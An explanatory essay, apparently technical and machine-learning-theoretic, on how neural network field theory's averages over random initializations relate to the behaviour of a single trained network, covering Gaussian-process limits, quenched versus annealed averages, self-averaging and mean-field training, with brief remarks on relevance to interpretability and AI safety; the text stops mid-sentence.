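# Ensemble statistics over initializations and the computation of one trained network

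## Random networks, training runs and field theories

Neural network field theory is a branch of machine-learning theory that uses the mathematics of statistical physics to describe large collections of neural networks. Its practitioners start from a recipe for generating random networks and calculate averages, correlations and other statistics over all the networks it can produce. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study one trained network, whose weights no longer change, and try to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. Some people who work on AI safety now want to use the mathematics of neural network field theory for interpretability. Whether it can be used this way is a question of logic as much as technique, because the theorems describe collections of networks, while a developer releases a single model.

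### Networks, runs and seeds

A neural network computes a function f(x; θ), where x is the input (such as an image or text, turned into numbers) and θ is the list of adjustable numbers, most of them weights. Each neuron multiplies its incoming signals by weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the total. Neurons are arranged in successive layers. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. For a given θ, the same input x always gives the same output f(x; θ). A chatbot may answer the same question differently, but only because the software around the network picks words at random from probabilities that the network computes.

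*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) divides the making of a network into two steps. First, the programmer initializes the network by drawing its parameters θ at random from a simple probability distribution p(θ), typically drawing each weight independently from a Gaussian. Then a learning algorithm moves θ to a final value θ*, at which the network's output f(x; θ*) is close to the desired output on the training data. The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which makes many small changes to θ, each reducing a measure of error called the loss.

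A training run takes a network from its starting weights to its final weights. The run's seed is the number that fixes its controlled randomness, usually the starting weights and the order of the training data, though hardware can add more randomness. The final weights θ* depend on the random starting weights as well as on the algorithm and the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed generally produce different networks.

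A distribution over a network's weights determines a distribution over the functions it computes. Suppose a toy network, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), has its two weights a and b drawn from a standard Gaussian. The draw a = 1.2, b = 0.5 gives a gentle rising curve, while a = −0.3, b = 4 gives a small, steep fall. The probability that f(2) is positive is one half, because f(2) is positive exactly when a and b have the same sign. An ensemble is a probability distribution over networks, a realization is one network drawn from it, and an observable is anything one can compute from a network, such as f(2).

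Theorists have a good reason to prefer the ensemble. Before training, no draw of the weights deserves more attention than any other, and Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the output of one random network "simply cannot be fundamental", whereas the ensemble's averages and correlations are. Papers sometimes blur the distinction between a single network and the ensemble. A network with fixed weights is one function, but *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) describes a neural network as also being "a probability distribution over functions", before correctly attributing the distribution to the architecture and the initialization.

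### Why wide random networks are Gaussian

The central result concerns width. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to n.

The weights are independent random variables, and the output weights aᵢ have mean zero and variance s². At a fixed input x, the output f(x) is then a sum of n independent random terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem its distribution over draws of the weights approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The factor 1/√n keeps the variance of f(x) the same for every n.

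The same argument works for several inputs at once. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process, and its mean and its covariance determine it completely. Here the mean is zero and the covariance is

K(x, x′) = s² · E_θ[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)],

where E_θ is the average over weights. K is an example of a kernel, a table of similarities between inputs. Two inputs that tend to excite the same random neurons have a large K, and a random network will tend to give them similar outputs.

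Radford Neal proved the one-layer result in the 1990s. It requires little more than a sum over many independent parts, so it extends to many architectures. Halverson lists deep networks, convolutional networks (where the number of channels plays the role of n) and attention networks (where the number of heads does). In a deep network, each layer's kernel follows from the previous layer's by a recursion, which Huang and Deng (2026) set out in full in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

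A field in physics assigns a number to every point of space, and a network assigns a number to every input, so an ensemble of networks is a random field over the space of inputs. Physicists specify a random field by an action S, with the probability of each configuration proportional to exp(−S). For a Gaussian process, S is quadratic, and physicists call such a theory free, meaning that it has no interactions. The literature often uses the name "quantum field theory" for this approach, although nothing in it is quantum.

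Real networks have finite width, and at finite width the distribution is not quite Gaussian. The departure shows up in the higher cumulants, numbers that summarize a distribution beyond its mean and covariance and that vanish for a Gaussian. Halverson derives the fourth one for the network above. At a single input, with m₄ for the average of aᵢ⁴, it is

(1/n) · ( m₄ E_θ[σ(w·x)⁴] − 3s⁴ E_θ[σ(w·x)²]² ).

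For Gaussian weights and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, the fourth cumulant is 15/n times the squared variance. At a width of n = 1,000, the excess kurtosis is 0.015, which makes the tails very slightly heavier than a Gaussian's. The sixth cumulant shrinks like 1/n², the eighth like 1/n³, and so on.

In the action, these corrections appear as terms beyond the quadratic one, which physicists call interactions. Roberts and Yaida describe interactions more concretely, as faint correlations between individual neurons that training needs in order to build useful representations. When a neuron receives infinitely many signals, these correlations average out by the law of large numbers. Roberts and Yaida therefore write the distribution over trained networks as its infinite-width form plus corrections of order 1/n, then 1/n², and calculate the first correction, whose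 size also depends on depth. Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Field Theories*, obtain interactions even at infinite width by making the weights statistically dependent on one another.

### Three ensembles

"The ensemble" can mean at least three things, which causes much confusion. The one described so far contains networks at initialization, before any training, and their outputs are noise with a known covariance.

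The second ensemble is the set of final networks we get by drawing starting weights many times and training each network to the end on the same data with the same algorithm. This ensemble matters most in practice, because every model a developer trains from a random start is a draw from something like it. A main goal of Roberts and Yaida's book is to calculate its distribution.

The third is the Bayesian posterior. It is obtained without gradient descent, by taking the initial distribution as a prior, multiplying each network's probability by the likelihood it assigns to the training data, and normalizing. Schoenholz, Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein (2017), in *A Correspondence Between Random Neural Networks and Statistical Field Theory*, connect this posterior to the initial ensemble by giving each network a probability proportional to exp(−loss), where the loss includes a penalty on large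 weights and a data term of adjustable strength. At zero strength, this is the distribution at initialization, and increasing the strength shifts probability towards networks that fit the data. They concede that the choice of ensemble "will always be somewhat arbitrary".

The posterior is often easier to calculate with than the ensemble of training runs, but the two can differ even for infinitely wide networks with squared error. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that both are then Gaussian processes, but with different means and covariances, and that the distribution gradient descent produces is in general not the posterior of any probabilistic model. The two coincide if one trains only the last layer and leaves the rest at its random starting values. A theorem about the posterior therefore needs a further argument before it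 applies to the ensemble of training runs, let alone to a single run.

In practice people train one network or a handful, but Demirtas and colleagues argue that there is nothing special about the starting points they happen to use. With unlimited computing power, therefore, "one would prefer to train *all* the networks" and average the results. This is reasonable advice for prediction, because averaging removes the variation due to the random seed. However, the average that theorists study is a function that no single run need produce, while a developer that spends its budget on one large run gets a single draw that still depends on the seed.

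### The case with an exact solution

The whole distribution has a closed form for one kind of trained ensemble. Its networks are very wide, use the 1/√n scaling above, and are trained to convergence on squared error by gradient descent with sufficiently small steps.

With so many weights contributing to the output, each has to move only a little for the output to change a lot. The network then stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

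f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

A second kernel governs how such a network learns. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the output at x and at x′, and it measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. At finite width, it depends on the draw of the weights and changes during training. As the width n goes to infinity, it becomes a sum over so many independent neurons that its random part averages out, and it stops changing during training. Every network in the ensemble then has the same tangent kernel throughout training, which is why it is called a "frozen kernel".

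Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels and f₀ for the function the network computed before training. The function at the end of training is

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

The trained network's output is its random initial function f₀ plus a correction, which uses the kernel Θ to spread the initial errors on the training points to other inputs. At the training inputs X, the output equals the labels Y exactly. Averaging over seeds removes f₀, which has mean zero, and leaves Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y. Halverson calls this the "mean prediction" of infinitely many infinitely wide networks trained for infinite time.

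Individual networks still differ in their predictions after training. Suppose there is one training point x₁ with label 1, and under the kernel, any correction at x₁ changes the output at a test point x by half as much. A network that starts with f₀(x) = 0.3 and f₀(x₁) = −0.2 ends with 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9 at x. Another that starts with f₀(x) = −0.4 and f₀(x₁) = 0.1 ends with −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05. Both fit the training point exactly, and the ensemble mean at x is 0.5. The exact solution gives that mean and the spread around it, but predicting a particular network's output requires its own f₀.

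The theory is exact only in the infinite-width limit, but it also approximately describes networks of finite width. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks of various widths, each with three hidden layers, on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. They found that the relative change in the tangent kernel fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the width. The formulas also matched the spread of predictions across real networks with different starting weights.

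The drawback of the frozen-kernel limit is that the hidden layers respond to any given input after training just as they did at random initialization. Researchers disagree about what counts as learning a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement that hidden activity must at least change during training. The frozen-kernel limit fails this minimum requirement. Halverson judges that this limit "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

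Even infinitely wide networks learn features if their output is scaled by 1/n instead of 1/√n, because the weights then have to move further to fit the data. Output scale has a similar effect in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell while the weights barely moved. Theorists call the first regime rich and the second lazy. The exact solution covers the lazy regime. Equations also describe how the population of neurons evolves in the rich regime, but they usually have no closed-form solution.

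### What interpretability looks for

Roberts and Yaida remark that how a trained network computes is already "entirely manifest", because the computation is just the list of weights and the instructions for applying them. They want to explain why training arrives at one function rather than another. Interpretability researchers find the list of weights close to useless, because a person cannot predict what the network will do next by reading billions of numbers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for understanding a network's decision-making, which is to know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

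A mechanism in this sense consists of features and the circuits that connect them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an example small enough to describe completely. They trained language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, then studied how one model selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. One neuron in the first layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network is an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text. It uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where that signal determines which mark the model writes.

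The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average activity, but performance collapsed when they removed the circuit and kept the rest. Much of this clarity comes from the unusual training, since circuits for the same tasks in ordinary dense models were about 16 times larger.

The description of this circuit refers to specific components, namely channels 985 and 460 and head 82 in layer 10. An ensemble average does not identify individual components like these. The neurons of a layer are statistically interchangeable at initialization, and Huang and Deng note that they may remain so across the distribution of networks even after the neurons in each network have specialized. One could calculate how often networks develop a neuron that detects quotation marks, but the average alone will not show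 whether a particular network has one, or which neuron it is.

For safety, the mechanisms of interest are those behind alignment-relevant properties, which bear on whether a model acts as its developers intend. Some of these properties are easy to define as observables, such as a model's refusal rate on a prompt, which is the share of its sampled replies that decline the request. A learned goal is harder to define, because two models can behave alike throughout training and pursue different things in a situation it didn't cover. Rare failures are easy to define but hard to measure. A harmful output that appears once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a test of ten thousand. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting behaviour in unseen situations among the field's aims.

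### Why alignment researchers want field theory

The January 2025 post *Renormalization Redux* bases its case on the character of the networks themselves, which it describes as less like exact programs than like large collections of shallow heuristics that interact in a partly random way. Physicists have long studied systems of that kind, in particular with renormalization, a family of methods for discarding fine detail step by step while keeping what matters at the scale of interest. The authors hope such methods could remove the noise from a network's tangled internal pathways and leave a cleaner description of what it does. In the discussion below the post, they say that neither of them thinks modern AI systems are nearly Gaussian, and that they expect the Gaussian theory to help mainly by filling gaps that other interpretability methods leave.

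Greenspan, Berman and colleagues turned this hope into a research agenda in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (February 2026). They object that current tools offer no guarantee about what they miss. Any explanation of a model leaves something out, and a dangerous behaviour could depend on the omitted part. They want tools that bound how much disturbances confined to the omitted detail can change a chosen safety-relevant observable. The bound must hold for every such disturbance, even an improbable and catastrophic one.

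A bound of that kind would concern a particular model, but most exact results in field theory so far concern distributions, such as those of untrained networks, trained networks or a Bayesian posterior. If a company is about to deploy a single model, what can it conclude about that model from a theorem about one of these distributions?

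## Averaging over weights and averaging over inputs

"The average output of a random neural network" can mean the average over many random draws of the weights θ at one fixed input x, or the average over many inputs x for one network whose weights θ are drawn once and then fixed. These averages can differ completely, but both are expected values of f(x; θ) and both may be written E[f], so a reader can mistake a theorem about the average over networks for one about the average over inputs. The average over inputs is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to deploy a particular model.

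### What one can average over

Besides weights and inputs, theorists average over the neurons in a layer and over possible training sets. In the table, p(θ) is the distribution of the weights, q(x) is the distribution of the inputs, hᵢ(x; θ) is the activity of neuron i in a layer of width n, and θ*(D) is the vector of final weights after training on dataset D.

| Averaged over | Held fixed | Formula | Question |
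|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The input | E_θ[f(x; θ)] = ∫ p(θ) f(x; θ) dθ | What do networks made by this recipe output at x, on average? |
| Inputs | The weights | E_x[f(x; θ)] = ∫ q(x) f(x; θ) dx | What does this network output, on average, over the inputs it will meet? |
| Neurons | The input and the weights | (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(x; θ)² | How strongly does this layer of this network respond to x? |
| Training sets | The input and the training procedure | E_D[f(x; θ*(D))] | What would the procedure produce at x, on average, if the data were collected afresh? |

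Field theory mostly uses averages over weights. The correlation functions of Demirtas and colleagues, for instance, are averages over θ of products of network outputs, with the inputs held fixed, such as E_θ[f(x₁) f(x₂) f(x₃) f(x₄)]. The kernel K is the two-input case. Safety testers mostly average over inputs for a single θ, as when they measure a refusal rate over a set of prompts or a loss on a test set.

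An average over neurons requires only one network and one input. Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, describe how practitioners use such averages as order parameters, the few summary quantities that characterize a large system. Practitioners choose the size of the initial weights and the learning rate so that these averages, and the changes that training makes to them, neither blow up nor vanish as the network grows. In a wide random layer, the neuron average is usually close to the corresponding weight average because the layer contains many neurons with independent weights. This is one way an ensemble calculation can give a number that holds in a single network, though the number describes the layer as a whole and not any particular neuron.

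The average over training sets resembles the weight average in one respect: it includes many models that nobody built.

### Quenched and annealed

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) call the average over inputs "quenched" and the average over the choice of weights "annealed". Their algorithm takes the weights of one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, and estimates its average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. They note that nearly all earlier work on wide random networks fixes the inputs and studies how outputs vary with the weights, whereas they fix the weights and vary the inputs.

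A weight average still appears in their results, but only when they grade the algorithm. If G(θ) is its estimate for the network M_θ, their theorem bounds

E_θ[ (G(θ) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ].

The inner average is taken over inputs to one network, and the outer average then gives the typical size of the error over many networks. The algorithm could therefore meet the bound and still do badly on a few of them.

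In an online discussion, one researcher who played a major part in the project called this distinction an "antimeme", an idea that resists being remembered. The researcher includes a slide on averaging over x versus averaging over θ in every talk on the subject, but by the end audience members still recommend *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. The researcher likes the book and finds the Gaussian-process results useful for building intuition, but says they address a different question.

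Readers who know "quenched" and "annealed" from physics textbooks can go wrong here, because in physics both words usually refer to averages over many samples. Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, gives the standard definitions, using a metal alloy with magnetic impurities at random positions. The atoms' magnetic moments, called spins, keep flipping, while the impurities stay where they are throughout the experiment. Disorder that stays put is quenched. If the impurities moved about as fast as the spins flip, the disorder would be annealed. For given impurities J, the partition function Z(J) adds up exp(−βH) over all arrangements of the spins, where H is the energy and β is the inverse temperature. Physicists derive the alloy's bulk properties from log Z. With d spins, the two averages are

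quenched: (1/d) E_J[log Z(J)]

annealed: (1/d) log E_J[Z(J)].

The annealed average is much easier to calculate, and it is never smaller than the quenched one. It can be far larger, because a few samples with a very large Z dominate the average of Z but barely change the average of log Z. Suppose 99 alloys in 100 have Z = 1 and the remaining one has Z = 1,000,000. The average of log₁₀ Z is 0.06, but log₁₀ of the average Z is 4.

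Both formulas average over J, so a textbook "quenched average" is an average over samples, whereas the quenched average of Wu and colleagues describes one network. Aubin warns that the textbook average need not describe any single alloy unless it is self-averaging, meaning that it varies less between samples as the samples get larger.

Winer and Hanin use the textbook definition with the roles changed. The statistical mechanics of learning usually treats the training data as the frozen impurities and the weights as the spins. They instead freeze the weights and vary the inputs, with the network's output as the energy H, to find which inputs give a typical random network an unusually large negative output. For each network they average exp(−βH(x)) over Gaussian inputs to get Z, then average log Z over networks. They report that the annealed shortcut is "not even close" for the networks they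 study.

A single linear neuron shows why. If H(x) = w·x and the weights w are standard Gaussian, then Z = exp(β²|w|²/2). Per weight, the quenched average is β²/2, which is 0.405 at β = 0.9. The annealed average is −½ ln(1 − β²), which is 0.83 at β = 0.9 and infinite for β ≥ 1, because rare neurons with very large weights dominate it.

In yet another usage, *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) applies "annealed" to feedforward networks, which have fresh random weights in every layer, and "quenched" to recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step.

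Wu and colleagues' usage is closest to that of probability theory. *Random Walks in Random Environments* (2007) considers a walker on a grid where each site has its own randomly chosen odds of a step in each direction. The quenched law describes walks on one given grid, and the annealed law averages over grids. Averaging can create properties that no walk on a single grid has. The next step on a given grid depends only on the walker's current position, but under the annealed law it also depends on the earlier steps, because they carry information about which grid the walker is on. Because conventions vary, it is safest to write E_θ or E_x and say which is meant.

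### A network small enough to calculate

With a single hidden layer, the setting of Wu and colleagues is simple enough to work through by hand. Let

M(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x),

where x is a list of n numbers and W₁ and W₂ are n × n tables of weights. Each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard Gaussian.

For any fixed input, the average of each output over the weights is 0, because reversing the sign of every weight in W₂ reverses the sign of every output, and the reversed network is exactly as probable as the original.

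Now fix the weights and average over the inputs. Hidden neuron j receives the sum wⱼ·x, where wⱼ is row j of W₁. Over Gaussian inputs this sum is Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance |wⱼ|². That variance is a total of n squared weights whose average size is 2/n, so it comes to about 2. ReLU turns the negative half of the bell curve into zeros, and the average of the result is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is √2/√(2π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.564. Every hidden neuron has roughly this average activity, and W₂ combines them:

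E_x[M_k(x)] ≈ 0.564 × (sum of row k of W₂).

If row k sums to 1.2, output k averages 0.68 over inputs. At n = 256, treating |wⱼ|² as exactly 2 typically shifts this average by only about 0.035.

Each row of W₂ has n entries of variance 2/n, so its sum has variance 2. Across networks, the input average of output k therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.564 × √2 ≈ 0.80 at any width. The weight average of 0 is correct, but it doesn't help predict the 0.68, which depends on the entries in row k.

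Other observables hardly depend on the draw. One example is the square of each output's input average, averaged over all n outputs. This mean square is close to 2/π ≈ 0.637 in almost every network. At n = 256 it varies by only about 9% between networks, and the variation shrinks like 1/√n. Without seeing the weights, one can predict it to within about a tenth, but cannot predict even the sign of the input average of output k.

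In a wide network both distributions are bell curves, so they are easy to confuse. At a typical fixed input, output k varies over networks with mean 0 and variance 2. In the network whose row k sums to 1.2, output k varies over inputs with mean 0.68 and a variance of about 1.36. Output k is positive in half of all networks at a given input, but in this network it is positive on about 72% of inputs.

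The gap is much wider for rare events. If a value of output k above 5 counts as a failure, the failure rate averaged over wide networks is about 2 in 10,000, but more than half of the networks fail on fewer than 1 input in 100,000. A minority of networks, in which output k is high on most inputs, raise the average. A network where output k averages 1.6 over inputs, two standard deviations above the mean, fails on about 18 inputs in 10,000. Random walks behave similarly. *Quenched and averaged large deviation rate functions for random walks* (2019) notes that the quenched and annealed laws agree about the long-run average but can differ greatly in the probabilities of rare events (large deviations).

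### When the two averages disagree about robustness

The kernel can mislead in the same way. For two independent Gaussian inputs x and x′, the weight average E_θ[M_k(x) M_k(x′)] is about 0.64, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. It would be natural to conclude that each network treats unrelated inputs somewhat alike. But within any one network, the outputs at two independently drawn inputs have a covariance of exactly zero. The general rule is

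total covariance = E_θ[covariance over inputs within one network] + covariance over networks of the input averages.

Here the first term is 0 and the last is 0.64. Each network has its own offset, such as the 0.68 above, which raises or lowers output k at x and x′ together. The positive kernel reflects only these offsets.

Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, proves that the same thing can happen when the two inputs are closely related. The motivation is a familiar weakness of image classifiers, which can label a picture a car with high confidence and then label it an aeroplane after a change too small to see. Jonasson studies deep networks with random weights, whose neurons output only +1 or −1 and each have a random bias, a constant added to the incoming signals. The theorem compares a network's output on an input with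 its output on an altered copy, and holds for many kinds of alteration, provided the copy rarely equals the original.

The covariance between the two outputs, taken over networks and inputs together, approaches a positive number. If the biases have the same variance as the total incoming signal, Jonasson's formula gives about 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that the outputs always agree. But within almost every individual network, the covariance over inputs approaches 0, so once we know how often the network outputs +1, its output on the original input does not help us predict its output on the copy. The entire 0.58 comes from differences between networks, some of which output +1 on most inputs and others −1. The joint average therefore makes these networks look fairly robust to small changes, although almost every one is about as sensitive as its overall proportion of +1 outputs allows.

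These networks are untrained, and their depth must grow with width within certain limits, so we cannot infer from the theorem how robust a real classifier is. But the theorem does show that a positive covariance over the ensemble does not always imply a positive covariance within its members.

### From a distribution to a mechanism

Two ensembles of wide networks can have the same Gaussian distribution of outputs, with the same covariance K, even if the networks in one are wired very differently from those in the other. We therefore can't infer from this distribution how a particular network computes, for instance that it blends small contributions from nearly all of its neurons.

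For a network with one hidden layer and one output, K depends on the output weights only through their variance. An ensemble of ReLU networks with 100,000 hidden neurons and Gaussian output weights can be made sparse by setting each output weight to zero with probability 99% and multiplying the surviving weights by 10. This leaves the variance of the weights, and therefore K, unchanged, so both ensembles converge to the same Gaussian process as the width goes to infinity. Even at 100,000 neurons, the excess kurtosis of the sparse ensemble's outputs is only about 0.018. But the output of a dense network depends on all 100,000 hidden neurons, while the output of a sparse one depends on only about 1,000. An interpretability researcher who wanted to know which neurons to switch off to change the output would therefore get very different answers for the two kinds of network.

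Finite-width corrections would distinguish the two ensembles, but these corrections are still ensemble statistics. The Gaussian describes the uncertainty of someone who knows how a network was produced but has not looked at its weights, whereas interpretability researchers have access to the weights.

A defender of the ensemble approach can reply that a distribution still constrains its members. If an observable barely varies over the ensemble, as with the mean square of 0.637, nearly every network has nearly the average value and need not be inspected individually. Even an average alone limits the number of exceptions. If failure rates average 1 in a million over an ensemble, at most 1% of its networks can fail more often than 1 time in 10,000, since a larger share would by itself raise the average above that level. The same reasoning applies to the theorem of Wu and colleagues. If the root-mean-square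 error over networks is ε, the error exceeds 10ε in at most 1% of them.

I think this reply is right as far as it goes, and how far depends on the observable.

The mean square of 0.637 has a small spread across the ensemble, so the ensemble statistics give a good estimate of it for a single network. They don't determine even the sign of output k's average over inputs, because that average has a large spread. The reply applies to a claim about mechanism only if the claim is expressed as an observable. For example, one could calculate how many hidden neurons an output depends on, but K does not contain that number.

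The network must also come from the ensemble being averaged over, and a trained network does not come from the ensemble at initialization. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest this may be because they lack guarantees for partly trained networks.

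As theorists, Simon and colleagues accept a similar limit. They want to predict coarse statistics accurately in the average case, not derive worst-case bounds, and they do not expect their theory to describe everything in a network. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to support the other.

An ensemble can also serve as a baseline for comparison with a trained network. Winer and Hanin describe their random networks as a null model for feature visualization, the search for the input that most excites a chosen neuron. If a trained neuron responds in ways that random weights would hardly ever produce, training is the likely cause. ARC relies on a broader version of this idea, that when a network lies many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, some structure in its weights must explain the difference.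 The size of the deviation does not show what that structure is. ARC hopes to identify it by monitoring the network throughout training, but its researcher Mike Winer admits that they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

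## When one large network behaves like the average

An ensemble average closely approximates a single network's value when the quantity varies little between networks. In the random networks worked through above, the mean square of the outputs' input averages varies less between networks as the width grows. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging. The input average of output k is not self-averaging, because its spread across networks is the same at every width.

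### What self-averaging means

An observable O is self-averaging if its relative variance over the ensemble vanishes as the system grows:

Var(O) / E[O]² → 0 as n → ∞.

Here n is the size of the system, usually the width of the network. The square root of this ratio is the relative spread, the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the relative spread is 1%, at least 99% of networks are within 10% of the mean.

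The ratio is undefined when the mean is zero, and a limit at infinite n does not show how wide a network must be. Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, avoid both problems by calling a quantity self-averaging if its variance over the ensemble is small compared with a chosen tolerance, such as the accuracy of an experiment.

Self-averaging is a property of an observable under a stated ensemble, not of a network, so the claim "large networks are self-averaging" is incomplete without a specified observable.

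Self-averaging is different from ergodicity, although people sometimes confuse them. In an ergodic system, one long trajectory visits the possible states in the same proportions as the ensemble, so a time average equals an ensemble average. Self-averaging depends on the size of the system rather than the length of observation, and a network with fixed weights has no trajectory to average over.

A central limit theorem for outputs describes the shape of their distribution but does not show that the distribution is narrow. With the 1/√n scaling, the output of a random network at a fixed input becomes Gaussian as n grows, but its variance stays the same, so the output is not self-averaging.

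Agreement between two training runs is only weak evidence of self-averaging. If 90% of runs give one value and 10% give another, two runs agree 82% of the time. Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to network size. For example, any two networks that fit the same training data perfectly agree on every training label, however narrow they are.

### Why averages over neurons settle down

A simple example is the mean squared activity of one ReLU layer at a fixed input. If the weights are independent Gaussians, neuron i receives a Gaussian signal with mean 0 and variance v. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the neuron's activity hᵢ has E[hᵢ²] = v/2 and E[hᵢ⁴] = 3v²/2. The variance of hᵢ² is 3v²/2 − v²/4 = 5v²/4, which is five times the square of its mean.

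A single neuron's squared activity thus has a relative spread of √5, or 224%, at any width. The layer's mean squared activity is an average of n independent terms like this one, so its relative spread is

√(5/n),

which is 14% at n = 256, 7% at n = 1,000 and about 2% at n = 10,000. Halving the spread takes four times the width.

Exact independence is not necessary. If the squared activities of two different neurons have correlation ρ, the relative variance of the layer's average is

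5 · [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

The first term vanishes as the layer grows, but the second vanishes only if ρ does. If ρ stays at 0.01, the relative spread never falls below 22%, however many neurons the layer has. The neurons in the second layer of a random network all receive signals from the same first layer, whose chance fluctuations give them a correlation of about 1/n. This correlation has little effect in a shallow, wide network, but it accumulates with depth.

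Helias and Dahmen explain why an average over neurons can replace an average over networks. They study recurrent networks from neuroscience, in which every neuron receives randomly weighted signals from all the others. The total signal into a neuron is a sum of many weakly correlated terms, so its distribution over time is roughly Gaussian. If the mean and variance of this distribution vary little from one random network to another, they must also vary little from one neuron to another within a single network, because the choice of neuron was arbitrary. Averaging over the neurons of one large network then gives nearly the same answer as averaging over many networks.

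To check whether the variation between networks vanishes, theorists consider two copies of the network with identical weights and average the product of their observables over the weights. If the result equals the product of the separate averages, the variance is zero. In the model that Helias and Dahmen analyse, this holds to leading order in the number of units. They point out that neuroscientists rely on self-averaging whenever they use a random network to model a real one, because they expect quantities such as firing rates not to depend on the particular draw of connections.

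### Neurons as independent draws during training

Training could easily destroy this independence, since all the neurons learn from the same data and adjust to one another's mistakes. It survives in wide networks whose output is scaled by 1/n, the scaling that allows features to change:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

With the 1/n scaling, the output is an average over neurons. At initialization it is close to zero, with random deviations of order 1/√n, so the random starting function f₀ shrinks toward zero as the network grows. In the frozen-kernel regime, f₀ survived training, which is why two networks predicted 0.9 and 0.05 at the same input. Whether a prediction self-averages therefore depends on how the designer scales the output.

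Under gradient descent on squared error, the change in neuron i's weights depends on those weights and on the network's current errors, y − f(x), at the training inputs. These errors are the same for every neuron, and each neuron barely affects them because it supplies only about 1/n of the output. The neurons also start with independent random weights, and they therefore remain nearly independent, like n draws from a single distribution that changes during training.

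Theorists find this distribution by looking for one that is consistent with itself. The distribution determines the network's output, the output determines the errors, and the errors determine how the distribution changes next. This is called a mean-field theory because each neuron responds to the average effect of all the others. The neurons can still divide up a task, because once many of them have learned one part, the error on that part shrinks and the rest respond to the remaining error.

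In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren tested the idea directly. They trained a wide two-layer network on a function of two variables, and its neurons' input weights formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. They then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each with the trained network as a fixed background, so that no new neuron could react to any other. Together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network built from them had a similar loss. The new neurons did not form the clover leaf when the background instead came from a different network, closer to the Gaussian-process regime.

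For deeper networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field*, collect the predictions and every layer's kernels throughout training into a list of order parameters q. Over random initializations, the probability density of q is proportional to exp(n·S(q)) for some function S, where n is the width, so the distribution becomes very sharply peaked as n grows. Where S is 0.1 below its maximum, the density is lower than at the peak by a factor of about 20,000 at n = 100 and about 10⁴³ at n = 1,000. In the infinite-width limit, the kernels and predictions follow one fixed path through training, and each neuron in a layer is an independent draw from the same random process.

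### When training follows a fixed path

Simulations led physicists to assume for years that a few order parameters would follow a fixed path in large networks. *Self-averaging and On-line Learning* (Reents and Urbanczik, 1998) gave conditions under which they provably do. In online learning, each training step uses one new random example. The ensemble here is the set of possible example sequences, and "large" refers to the number of inputs N, not the width of a hidden layer.

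A simple case is a perceptron, a single neuron with a yes-or-no output, that learns to imitate another perceptron. The first is called the student and the second the teacher. Two order parameters describe the student's progress: the overlap r between its weights and the teacher's, and the squared length q of its weights. Together with the fixed length of the teacher's weights, these give the angle between the two sets of weights, which determines how often the student is wrong. For a student with N weights, one example usually changes r and q by an amount of order 1/N, so visible progress takes about N examples, and by then much of the randomness in individual examples has averaged out.

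The general theorem covers any learning rule with a fixed number of order parameters that satisfies the following conditions:

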